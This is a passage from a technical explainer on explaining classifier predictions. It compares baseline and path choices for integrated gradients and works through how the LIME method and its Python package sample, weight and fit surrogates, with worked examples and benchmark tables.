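over training examples x′ and positions α, both drawn at random. Each draw needs only one gradient. They designed the method for use during training, where it penalises a model for unwanted attributions and one draw per example is enough. Explaining a single image takes many more. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500, and found that the total converged more slowly than with a single baseline.

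When attributions are averaged over baselines drawn from the training examples, they add up to the score at the input minus the average score over those examples. For x₁·x₂ at the input (2, 3), if the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common, the features get 2.5 and 3. Their total of 5.5 is the score of 6 minus the average baseline score of 0.5. The attributions now explain why the model scores this input higher than a typical training example. If a two-class model's average probability for a class is 0.5 and it wrongly predicts that class with probability 0.95, the attributions add up to only 0.45.

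Erion and colleagues compared the method with plain integrated gradients on 18 benchmarks using synthetic data. It scored higher on 17, mostly by only a few per cent. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* nevertheless reports that the approach makes choosing a baseline easier. The approach's intermediate images are also odd, since each one superimposes two unrelated photos.

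### How much the baseline matters in practice

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines without naming a best one. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and recorded how far the logit fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most alternatives, and the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

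A more recent comparison, in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), uses DiffID, a measure that combines two tests. One adds pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and the other removes them in the same order. Each test averages the model's confidence across the steps. DiffID is the average for adding minus the average for removing, so a high value means that adding the top-ranked pixels raises confidence quickly and removing them lowers it quickly.

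On 500 ImageNet photos and a ResNet18 network, plain integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photo. Changing only the baseline almost doubled the score. These results are stronger evidence that the choice of baseline matters than that the blurred copy is best, because a test can favour a baseline that resembles the way the test removes pixels.

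### Baselines for text

Text has no equivalent of a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero embedding represents the least important word possible. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. Another common choice is the padding token, which software adds to make texts equally long. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that training never gives this token's embedding a meaning, so it could lie close to some real words and far from others.

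Enguehard prefers the mask token, which replaces the hidden words that models such as BERT are trained to predict. In tests on three such models and three sets of film reviews, using the mask token instead of padding improved plain integrated gradients in all nine combinations. One measure was how much the predicted class's probability fell after removing the top-ranked 20% of words. This fall grew from 0.251 to 0.445 for DistilBERT on short reviews, and from 0.117 to 0.302 for BERT on long reviews.

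Most chatbots are built on autoregressive models, which predict the next token and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that these models have no trained baseline, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The paper uses the mask token of a diffusion language model as the baseline, because that model learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. The poor results that *Jacobian Scopes* reports for large language models came from a baseline of zeros.

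Texts also contain special tokens that mark their beginning, end or padding. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps these tokens unchanged in the baseline, so their attributions are zero and the words' attributions add up to the whole total. The paper lists the mean embedding as a fourth option for the baseline, alongside zeros, padding and the mask.

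The baseline's score needs checking for text as well. With two classes, no baseline can score near zero for both, because the probabilities add up to 1. If a fully masked review already scores 0.7 for "negative" and the original review scores 0.9, the word contributions add up to only 0.2.

### Why the straight line adds speckle

Even with a good baseline, most inputs on the straight line between the baseline and the actual input are unlike anything in the training data. The model's gradients there can be erratic, and integrated gradients adds them to the total like any others.

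Kim and colleagues attribute the resulting speckle to the straight-line path, which introduces everything at the same rate. At α = 0.1, the cat's outline and the finest texture of its fur are both at a tenth of their final strength. Networks are very sensitive to fine texture, so it can produce large gradients before the image has a recognisable shape. These gradients appear as scattered bright dots, often in the background.

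A different path can avoid some of this. As with the curved paths for x₁·x₂, changing the path can change how much is attributed to each feature, but not the total.

### Changing the order in which the image appears

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced a method that changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Kim and colleagues moved 10% of the features at each step. In the paper, a map for a flower pot has less noise outside the pot than the straight-line map. A drawback is that the path depends on the score being explained. The lynx and tabby logits follow different paths, so subtracting one map from the other no longer gives the map for their difference. The steps also have to run one after another. Kim and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with three networks, and it scored below plain integrated gradients in three of the nine combinations.

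*Blur integrated gradients* starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. This fixes both the baseline and the path, so users can't use it to compare the photo with a black image. Kim and colleagues found that it emphasised outlines. It scored 0.312 on ImageNet with ResNet18, compared with 0.159 for the straight-line path from a black image.

Kim and colleagues' own method, *spectral integrated gradients*, uses singular value decomposition to write the difference between photo and baseline as a weighted sum of simple patterns. In natural photos, patterns with large weights tend to capture broad shapes, and those with small weights tend to capture fine detail. The path introduces the patterns with the largest weights first. By default, the pattern with the largest weight grows from α = 0 to 0.4, one with half that weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and those with the smallest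 weights from about 0.6 to 1.

The method scored 0.342 on ImageNet with ResNet18 and had the highest DiffID in seven of the nine combinations. It took about 16% longer than plain integrated gradients. However, it is sensitive to how much the patterns' growth periods overlap. On pet photos with ResNet18, raising the overlap setting from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the score from 0.521 to 0.363, below the straight line's 0.379. The method also did not clearly help on text, where heavy patterns in the embeddings don't correspond to broad meaning.

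The spectral path can also move a pixel that matches the baseline away from its starting value and back, and the pixel may receive credit along the way. For example, if the image differs from the baseline by 1 and 1 in the top row of four pixels and by 1 and 0 in the bottom row, the heaviest pattern alone changes the last pixel by about 0.45, which the second pattern later cancels. This reduces the blindness to the baseline's colour, but pixel values no longer move in only one direction, so a feature that can only raise the score could get a negative attribution.

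The advantage over plain integrated gradients depends heavily on the baseline, as Kim and colleagues' DiffID scores on the 500 ImageNet photos show.

| Method | Zeros | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path outperforms the straight line by 0.189 with a baseline of zeros, but by only 0.010 with a blurred copy of the image. With the mean colour as the baseline, the guided path performs best. A comparison of paths that uses only one baseline can therefore credit the path with an improvement that a better baseline would also have produced.

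### Changing the average or the reference

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight-line path but average over many baselines along it. A baseline at position s uses only the gradients between s and the input, so gradients near the input are used for almost every baseline and those near the original baseline for very few. With evenly spread baselines, this is equivalent to weighting the gradient at each position α by α, so it needs no more computation than the plain method.

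They prove that this cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third, and confirm it on three functions of three variables. But for a linear function, every attribution halves while the typical size of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise becomes larger relative to the signal. The attributions also add up to the score at the input minus the average score along the line, instead of the full change in score.

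The weighting is especially awkward for saturated networks, whose scores change early on the line. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with x going from 0 to 2, it reduces the attribution of x from 1 to ¼. It also gives more weight to the late, flat stretches of the line, which already contribute too much in image classifiers. Kamalov and colleagues don't test the method on images or text.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a reference prediction instead of a reference image, with the same probability for every class (0.001 each for 1,000 classes). The method alters the photo step by step so that the model's probabilities approximately follow the shortest route to that reference. It measures the route with Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It then adds up the gradients of the logit along the path of altered images.

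This removes the need to choose a colour, but the altered image may not reach equal probabilities, and the attributions explain only the change between the original image and the altered one. The full method must also solve a system of equations at every step. Martino and Tschiatschek compared it with ten other methods on six ImageNet networks, using a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence. It scored highest on five networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for plain integrated gradients.

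On the ordinary insertion test, Blur integrated gradients did better, with 0.563 against 0.492. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this may be partly because the test also uses blurring. Their own method needs smoothing to do well, but smoothing can remove detail at the edges of objects. They also suggest a reference in which two chosen classes tie, which would suit a photo of a tabby labelled "lynx", but they haven't tested it.

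### Paths through real words

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line through embedding space with a path that stays close to real words. The method starts from the input word, picks a suitable neighbour from the vocabulary, and adjusts any entries of the neighbour's embedding that don't lie between the current point and the baseline. It then repeats the search from that neighbour. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for real words near each one.

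With padding as the baseline, Sanyal and Ren's method did better than plain integrated gradients and three other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on short reviews, the average distance from the path to the nearest real word was 0.229, compared with 0.344 for plain integrated gradients. Removing the top words lowered the probability by 0.310, compared with 0.248.

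Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, and plain integrated gradients scored better on that second measure in all nine combinations. The advantage of the discretized path had depended on a poor baseline. Enguehard also objects that both methods change all the words at once, so the intermediate sentences can differ greatly in meaning from the original, even if each point is close to a real word.

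Enguehard's alternative moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and leaves the others in place. It beat plain integrated gradients in most of the tests, but took about five days to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 long reviews. The integration isn't strictly necessary, because by completeness a word's entries add up to the score of the full text minus the score with that word masked, which can be computed with two runs of the model. A method that measures the effect of removing each word can also be expected to do well on a test that removes words.

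Attributions computed by removing each feature separately do not satisfy completeness overall. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with a baseline of zeros, removing either feature lowers the score by 6, so the attributions total 12 when the score is 6.

### Reporting the choice

A published map should include a description of its baseline precise enough for someone else to rebuild it. For an image, the description should give the colour after preprocessing, the width of the blur, or the source and number of training examples. For a text, it should give the baseline token and any special tokens left unchanged. It should also include the model's score at the baseline, and the path if it isn't straight.

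The report should show at least two maps, drawn on the same colour scale, using baselines that differ in the suspected feature. For the black cat, black and the mean colour would be a good pair, and for a film review, the mask token and the zero vector. It is best to choose the pair before seeing the maps, since people tend to prefer the map that matches their expectations. If the fur stands out only against the mean colour, the report should say that the fur raised the score for "panther" compared with an image of average colour.

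## Running LIME on an image or a text

LIME explains a prediction in seven steps:

1. Split the image into superpixels, or the text into distinct words.
2. Draw random masks, each with a 1 for every part to keep and a 0 for every part to remove.
3. Build the altered copy that each mask describes.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score.
5. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
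6. Fit the surrogate, a linear model that predicts the score from the mask.
7. Show the parts with the largest coefficients, which are their attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a search among simple models g for the one that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the score, πₓ gives each copy's weight, L is the error of g on the weighted copies, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The surrogate could be a small decision tree, but they used a linear model with the error

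L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over the copies z and their masks z′. The penalty Ω is zero if at most K coefficients differ from zero and infinite otherwise, so K limits how many words or superpixels the explanation can contain.

Ribeiro also wrote a Python package for LIME. Its code differs from the 2016 paper at most of these steps, so a map made with the default settings doesn't quite follow the paper's method.

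| Step | 2016 paper | Package, images | Package, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Superpixels from any standard algorithm, or words | Quickshift superpixels | Distinct words |
| Masks | Random number of parts kept | Each part kept with probability ½ | Random number of words removed |
| Replacement | Grey for superpixels | Superpixel's mean colour | None, the word disappears |
| Copies | 5,000 or 15,000 in text experiments | 1,000 | 5,000 |
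| Distance | Euclidean for images, cosine for text | Cosine, between masks | Cosine, between masks |
| Kernel width | Tuned by cross-validation | 0.25 | 25, equivalent to 0.25 |
| Fit | Lasso, then least squares | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |

### Splitting the input

Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups pixels around the same dense cluster of points into a superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, report an average of about 60 superpixels per image. LIME gives each superpixel one attribution, so it can't separate the effects of the tip of the cat's ear and the sofa behind it if they have similar colours and end up in the same superpixel.

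The package splits a text at every character that isn't a letter, a digit or an underscore, so "isn't" becomes "isn" and "t". It also removes every occurrence of a word at once, so a mask that drops "t" damages every "isn't" and "don't" in a review. It treats "Good" and "good" as different words. Users can supply their own splitting rule, which helps when negation matters.

By default, LIME gives every use of a word in a text the same attribution, even if "good" appears once in "good acting" and once in "not good". Turning off the package's "bow" option (short for "bag of words") gives each position its own attribution. The documentation recommends this only for classifiers that use word order, but that now includes most neural text classifiers. With the option off, the package replaces each removed word with the string "UNKWORDZ". Language models are not trained to treat that string as a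 gap, so for a model like BERT it makes sense to use the model's own mask token instead.

### Building the altered copies

In the paper, removed superpixels turn grey, but the package fills each one with its own average colour. (A comment in the source code describes the default as the average colour of the whole image, but the code averages over each superpixel separately.) This keeps the copies closer to real photos, but a flat patch of snow looks almost the same after it is filled with its average colour. The score barely changes, so the patch's attribution is near zero however much the model relies on snow. Garreau and Mardaoui note this risk for any part of the image that resembles its replacement. Integrated gradients has the same problem with a black object on a black baseline, and the same remedy works for both. The package accepts a fixed fill colour, and a second run with a contrasting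 colour shows whether the first fill concealed anything.

For images, the LIME package builds each mask with an independent coin flip per superpixel. With 60 superpixels, about 99% of the copies are missing between 20 and 40 of them. The classifier therefore mostly receives photos with about half their content painted over, although "local" in LIME's name suggests small changes to the original.

Text masks vary more than image masks in how much they remove. The package picks at random how many words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks which words. So nearly complete texts are as common as nearly empty ones. For both images and texts, the first copy is the unaltered original.

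### Weighting the copies

The package gives a copy at distance D from the original the weight

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²)

where ν is the kernel width. The paper's formula has σ² in place of 2ν², so the package's width of 0.25 corresponds to a σ of about 0.35. The distance is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask of all ones, which works out as 1 − √(share of parts kept). For text, the package multiplies distances by 100 and sets the width to 25, which gives the same weights.

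| Share of parts removed | Distance | Weight at width 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

The weight depends only on how many parts are missing, so a copy missing a small piece of sky gets the same weight as one missing the cat's face. For an image with 60 superpixels, the weight falls from 0.76 for a copy missing 20 of them to 0.24 for a copy missing 40, which is only a moderate difference.

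Other packages implement LIME with quite different settings. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around Ribeiro's code, has a default kernel width of 25 for images and makes 5,000 copies. Image distances never exceed 1, so a width of 25 in the kernel above would give every copy a weight of more than 0.999. DEEL's version makes only 150 copies and uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45. Since the kernel width can change the attributions considerably, anyone publishing a map should name the package as well as the method.

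### Fitting the surrogate

Finding the best K words exactly would mean comparing too many combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the search with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They relax the penalty until K words enter the model, then refit the model using only those words by weighted least squares.

The package selects parts differently. If the user asks for more than six parts, it fits a model to all of them, keeps those with the largest coefficients in absolute value, and fits again. For six or fewer, it adds parts one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. The default is ten words for a text, while the default limit for an image is so high that every superpixel is kept.

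The final fit is a ridge regression, which minimises

Σ π × (f − β₀ − β·z′)² + λ × Σ βⱼ²

with λ = 1. Here β₀ is an intercept, which the paper's surrogate doesn't have, and β is the list of attributions. The second term pulls the attributions towards zero. With 1,000 copies of an image, the pull typically amounts to less than 1%.

Most of the computing time goes into running the classifier. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 copies, but about 10 minutes for a photo classified by Google's Inception network. The same set of copies can explain several classes. By default, the image explainer fits a separate surrogate for each of the five most probable classes, so explaining "tabby" as well as "lynx" doesn't require running the classifier again.

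The text explainer has a less helpful default, which is to explain class 1, counting from zero, whichever class the model predicted. If a film-review classifier has "negative" as class 0 and wrongly predicts it, the default explanation is for "positive", so the words that led to the error have negative attributions.

### A two-word text worked by hand

Suppose a classifier gives the text "not good" a 0.2 probability of being "positive". Only four copies are possible, and the surrogate is easy to compute if they all have the same weight.

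| Copy | Probability of "positive" | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.175 |
| Empty text | 0.5 | 0.625 |

With equal weights and no ridge penalty, a word's attribution is the average score of the copies that contain it minus the average score of those that don't. This gives 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 for "good" and 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45 for "not". The intercept is 0.625.

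The surrogate is wrong by 0.125 on every copy, and no other linear model has a smaller total squared error. The classifier's behaviour on the four copies follows the formula

0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.2 × not − 0.5 × good × not

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The last term is an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when both words are present. It is the largest effect of the words in the formula, but a linear surrogate has no term for it. The fit therefore gives half of it to each word, which turns +0.4 into +0.15 and −0.2 into −0.45.

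This can mislead someone looking for the cause of an error. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, so the word slightly lowered the score in this text, even though its attribution of +0.15 suggests the opposite. The attribution is the average of the word's effect without "not" (+0.4) and its effect with "not" (−0.1).

The package reports two numbers that can help reveal a poor fit. One is the surrogate's prediction for the original input, which here is 0.325, while the classifier's output is 0.2. The other is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for. Here it is 0.78, which seems fairly high even though the surrogate gets the direction of one of its two words' effects wrong.

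With its default sampling and weights, the package would give about +0.22 and −0.38 for the same text. Almost all the weight falls on the two one-word copies. These copies fix the difference between the attributions at 0.6 but barely constrain the sum, so the ridge penalty pulls the sum towards zero. The penalty has much less effect in a longer text.

### Reading and drawing the result

Attributions for a probability are on the same scale as the probability, so people can subtract them from it. In an example from the package's introduction, a random forest assigns a newsgroup post to "atheism" with probability 0.58. The words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the post's header, have attributions of 0.14 and 0.11 towards that class. Removing both words should leave 0.58 − 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.33 (the introduction prints 0.31). A blog post included with the code reports that the probability fell to about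 that level.

The same subtraction fails for "not good". Subtracting the attribution of "good" predicts a probability of 0.05, but the classifier returns 0.3 with the word deleted. Deleting the top words and rerunning the classifier takes a moment and exposes such interactions.

For an image, the package by default marks only the five superpixels with the largest positive attributions, and it can also blank out the rest of the picture. This leaves out the superpixels that count against the label, which someone investigating a wrong prediction often wants to see. Another setting colours supporting superpixels green and opposing ones red, but the strength of the colour doesn't reflect the size of the attribution, so it is safer to print the attributions beside the picture. VisuaLIME, a package written partly to fix the colouring, calls it "somewhat misleading".

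Ribeiro and colleagues displayed only the superpixels with positive weights for a photo of an acoustic guitar and a Labrador. Inception's most probable label was "electric guitar" (0.32), followed by "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The superpixels for "electric guitar" covered the fretboard. The researchers concluded that the mistake was reasonable, since both kinds of guitar have a fretboard. The display can't show whether the guitar's body counted against "electric guitar", although the same fit had already produced the body's weight.

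### What the attributions converge to

Because the masks are random, two runs give somewhat different attributions. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the attributions for an image converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. These values depend only on the model, the image and the settings. Their proof ignores the ridge penalty, which is negligible when copies far outnumber superpixels.

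The number of copies the theorem requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/ν²). The exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width, so the theorem is no guide to how many copies to use. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor in such cases, but in their experiments on simple models, runs with 1,000 copies came close to the predicted values.

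When the kernel is very wide, all copies count equally, and a superpixel's attribution in the limit is the average score over copies that keep it minus the average over copies that remove it, as in the two-word text. For any kernel width, the limit is also linear in the model. The attributions for a sum of two models are the sum of their attributions, so a random forest's attributions are the average of its trees' attributions.

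**Linear image models.** If the score is a sum of pixel values times fixed coefficients, a superpixel's attribution is

Σ coefficient × (pixel value − fill value)

over the pixels in the superpixel. The kernel width has no effect on this result. Summing integrated gradients over the superpixel, with the fill as the baseline, gives the same number.

The formula shows how much the fill matters. For a superpixel of three pixels with brightnesses of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and a model whose coefficient is 1 for each, a black fill gives an attribution of 2.1. The default fill, the average of 0.7, gives 0.2 + 0 − 0.2 = 0, even though the model's output depends on the superpixel's brightness. A black fill can also hide a superpixel's influence. When Garreau and Mardaoui used one to run LIME on a handwritten digit, an entirely black superpixel got an attribution of zero although the model's coefficients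 there were large.

Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a shape detector, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a given shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape and LIME blacks out the superpixels it hides. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as they should. If the shape extends across p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1).

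This follows from the difference of averages. In copies that keep a given one of the p superpixels, the detector fires only if the coin flips also keep the other p − 1, which has probability 1/2^(p−1). The detector never fires in copies that remove it.

| Superpixels covering the shape | Attribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
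| 6 | 0.031 | 0.19 |

Removing all the superpixels changes the score by 1 in every row, but the attributions don't always add up to 1, so LIME doesn't satisfy completeness. The attributions also depend on where quickshift draws the superpixel boundaries. If a model needs a coat pattern that covers six superpixels, LIME gives each of them 0.031, compared with 1 for a single superpixel containing an ear tuft that the model needs. In a run with 1,000 copies, random errors could easily hide the coat pattern. If even a sliver of a needed shape crosses into a second superpixel, both superpixels get 0.5, regardless of how much of the shape each contains.

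**Text models.** Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived similar limits for classifiers that use TF-IDF values. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and it is high for a word that is common in the text but rare in the collection the text comes from. In their version, a word's value is the number of times it occurs in the text multiplied by

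log((N + 1) / (Nⱼ + 1)) + 1

where N is the number of documents in the collection and Nⱼ is the number that contain the word. Dividing all the values by the square root of the sum of their squares then gives the text's vector a length of 1.

For example, if "the" occurs in all 999 reviews of a collection and "awful" occurs in 9, the logarithmic factor is 1 for "the" and 5.6 for "awful". In a text that contains "the" twice and "awful" once, their values are 2 and 5.6 before scaling, and 0.34 and 0.94 after.

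A word's attribution is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value if the score is a linear function of the TF-IDF values, the text is long and no single word dominates it. For example, a word with a coefficient of 0.5 and a value of 0.2 gets an attribution of about 0.14. The factor exceeds 1 because the scaling raises the values of the remaining words when LIME deletes others. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this formula for an infinitely wide kernel, but it also closely matched the results of 100 runs at the default width on a text with 29 distinct words.

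They also looked at rules based on whether words are present. One model outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words and a wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a weight of about 0.7 and each of the others about 0.2. The ranking is sensible, since "food" is enough by itself. But deleting "about" from this review wouldn't change the output, because "food" would still be there. The weight of 0.2 for "about" comes entirely from copies of the review in which "food" is missing.

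These are all much simpler than a modern classifier. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extended the theory to a network with a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens. They derived LIME's attributions from the network's parameters and compared them with its attention weights, which some researchers use as explanations. In one review, "popular" had the largest attention weight, while LIME gave "questionable" a strongly negative attribution. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against a class. Large language models have dozens of attention layers, and the paper has no comparable formula for them.

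### What LIME cannot express

LIME can only detect effects that appear when parts of the input are removed. It therefore cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", an example given by Ribeiro and colleagues. By default, LIME fills each removed superpixel with its average colour, so a sepia photo stays sepia in every copy, the score hardly changes, and all the attributions are close to zero. With a grey fill, each removal takes away a little of the tint, so the attributions spread over the whole picture, roughly in proportion to the area of each superpixel. A reader could not tell from either map that the model was responding to the colour of the print.

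The copies also never show the cat moved, enlarged or turned upside down, so LIME can't test whether the label depends on the cat's position, size or orientation. Copies of a text keep the remaining words in their original order, so LIME can't test whether a classifier confuses "the dog bit the man" with "the man bit the dog."

A missing word can't receive an attribution either, because the copies contain only words from the original text. Suppose a classifier recognises complaints by the words "refund" and "broken", and it labels a complaint "praise" because the customer used neither. LIME will distribute the score among the words in the text. To find the real cause, someone has to add "refund" and run the classifier again.

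## How LIME's weights change between runs and settings

Two runs of LIME on the same photo and classifier can give different maps. Part of the difference is chance, because each run draws its own random masks. The rest comes from settings: the number of altered copies, how the input is divided into parts, the kernel width, and what replaces a removed part. More copies reduce the chance variation but don't remove the effect of the other settings, so anyone with two conflicting maps needs to find out whether chance or settings caused the difference.

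### Random masks and the number of copies

The text "not good" has only four possible different copies. If LIME draws eight copies by coin flips, each of the four has a 10% chance of never appearing. If we ignore the kernel and the ridge penalty, the attributions for "positive" depend heavily on which one is missing.

| Copy that never appears | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| None, and all are equally common | +0.15 | −0.45 |
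| Empty text | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| "not" | +0.40 | −0.70 |
| "good" | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| "not good" | +0.40 | −0.20 |

The interaction between the two words causes all of this variation. If the score were a sum of one effect per word, any three of the four copies would give the same attributions. Random sampling can change an attribution only through the part of the classifier's behaviour that the surrogate fails to fit. A photo with 60 superpixels has about 10¹⁸ possible copies, so a run that samples 1,000 misses nearly all of them.

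Ordinary regression theory gives a rough estimate of the resulting error. If the copies have equal weight and far outnumber the parts, an attribution typically differs from its long-run value by about 2s/√n, where n is the number of copies and s is the surrogate's typical error on one copy. With s = 0.1 and 1,000 copies, that is about 0.006, so an attribution of 0.005 could easily change sign in the next run. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. A narrow kernel increases the error because fewer copies have enough weight to affect the fit noticeably.

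The variation also differs between inputs, so stable weights for one text don't show that the weights for another will be stable. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. For one post, classified as either electronics or cryptography, the top three words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. With a classifier for Christianity and atheism, the top words could differ between runs.

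### Why the convergence bounds give no usable number

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved how many copies of a text are enough to bring LIME's attributions close to their long-run values. If the score never exceeds 1, the total error is below ε, with probability 1 − η, once the number of copies reaches

2⁹ × 70⁴ × d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of distinct words and ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a review with 29 distinct words, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁹⁵ copies. Only 537 million different copies of such a review exist.

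The number is so large because each step of the proof is conservative. Wherever the proof requires a lower bound on a copy's weight, it uses the weight of an empty text, 0.0003 at the default width. The final formula includes the reciprocal of this weight raised to the twentieth power. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the dependence on the number of words is also too pessimistic, since their experimental results didn't get much worse for longer texts.

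The theorem guarantees that attributions will be close to the predicted values if LIME uses enough copies, but fewer copies may also be enough. In 100 runs on a simple rule-based model, attributions from 50 copies varied greatly, while those from 5,000 stayed close to the predicted values. In practice, the only way to find out whether a run used enough copies is to repeat it and see how much the attributions change.

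### How the kernel width can change a sign

The kernel width still has an effect however many copies LIME uses. In the earlier "not good" example, if the four copies are equally common and there is no ridge penalty, narrowing the kernel gives the empty text less weight.

| Kernel width | Weight of the empty text | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1 | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.61 | +0.12 | −0.48 |
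| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.70 |

With almost no weight on the empty text, the surrogate only has to fit the other three copies, which it can do exactly. The −0.10 for "good" is its effect when "not" is present, no longer averaged with its effect when "not" is absent. Both −0.10 and +0.15 are correct, but the negative weight better explains why this particular text scored 0.2. The package's default result of about +0.22 falls outside the table's range because of the ridge penalty.

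Mardaoui and Garreau found the same effect in a real restaurant review. The word "came" had a negative attribution at a width of about 0.1 and a positive attribution above 0.2, not far below the default of 0.25. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width. Other models are less sensitive to it. For a small decision tree, changing the width from 0.05 to 0.35 altered the attributions slightly but did not change how the words ranked.

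A narrow neighbourhood can give a better explanation when a model relies on different features for different inputs. Zhang and colleagues created synthetic tabular data where they knew which features mattered near each point. For one of these points, LIME picked features that mattered across the whole dataset when it used its default sampling. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth, LIME found the three features that mattered locally.

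LIME's explanations vary more between runs when the kernel is narrow. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained 100 ImageNet photos with ten random seeds each. At a width of 0.25, the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of 20 had about 11 superpixels in common. The surrogate's R² was close to zero.

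These results don't apply directly to the package's default settings, because Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance and the package uses cosine distance. At this kernel width, Euclidean distance gives a copy missing one superpixel a weight of about one ten-millionth. With cosine distance, a copy missing one of 20 superpixels keeps more than 99% of its weight. A kernel width that works well with one distance measure can fail badly with another, so a report on a LIME map should state both.

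### Segmentation and the scanned documents

The choice of superpixels determines which parts of an image LIME can weight and how many weights it has to estimate. In September 2026, Telnoff and colleagues measured the effect on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 of the scans and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused.

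They compared quickshift with SLIC, another standard algorithm, which produces more compact superpixels. They also tried divisions designed for documents. One used the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, another used a plain grid of 4 by 4 cells, and the rest combined boxes with grids. For each division, they ran LIME repeatedly with new masks and computed the rank correlation between the resulting attributions, which is 1 if two runs rank the regions in the same order.

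| Division of the page | Correlation between runs | Surrogate's R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

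The last two columns give scores for the adding (insertion) and removing (deletion) tests that DiffID combines, with black as the fill. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Text boxes did best on both. Quickshift's deletion score is also low, but its insertion score is almost the same. The classifier had low confidence on most partly black pages, whether the regions with the largest attributions were visible or hidden.

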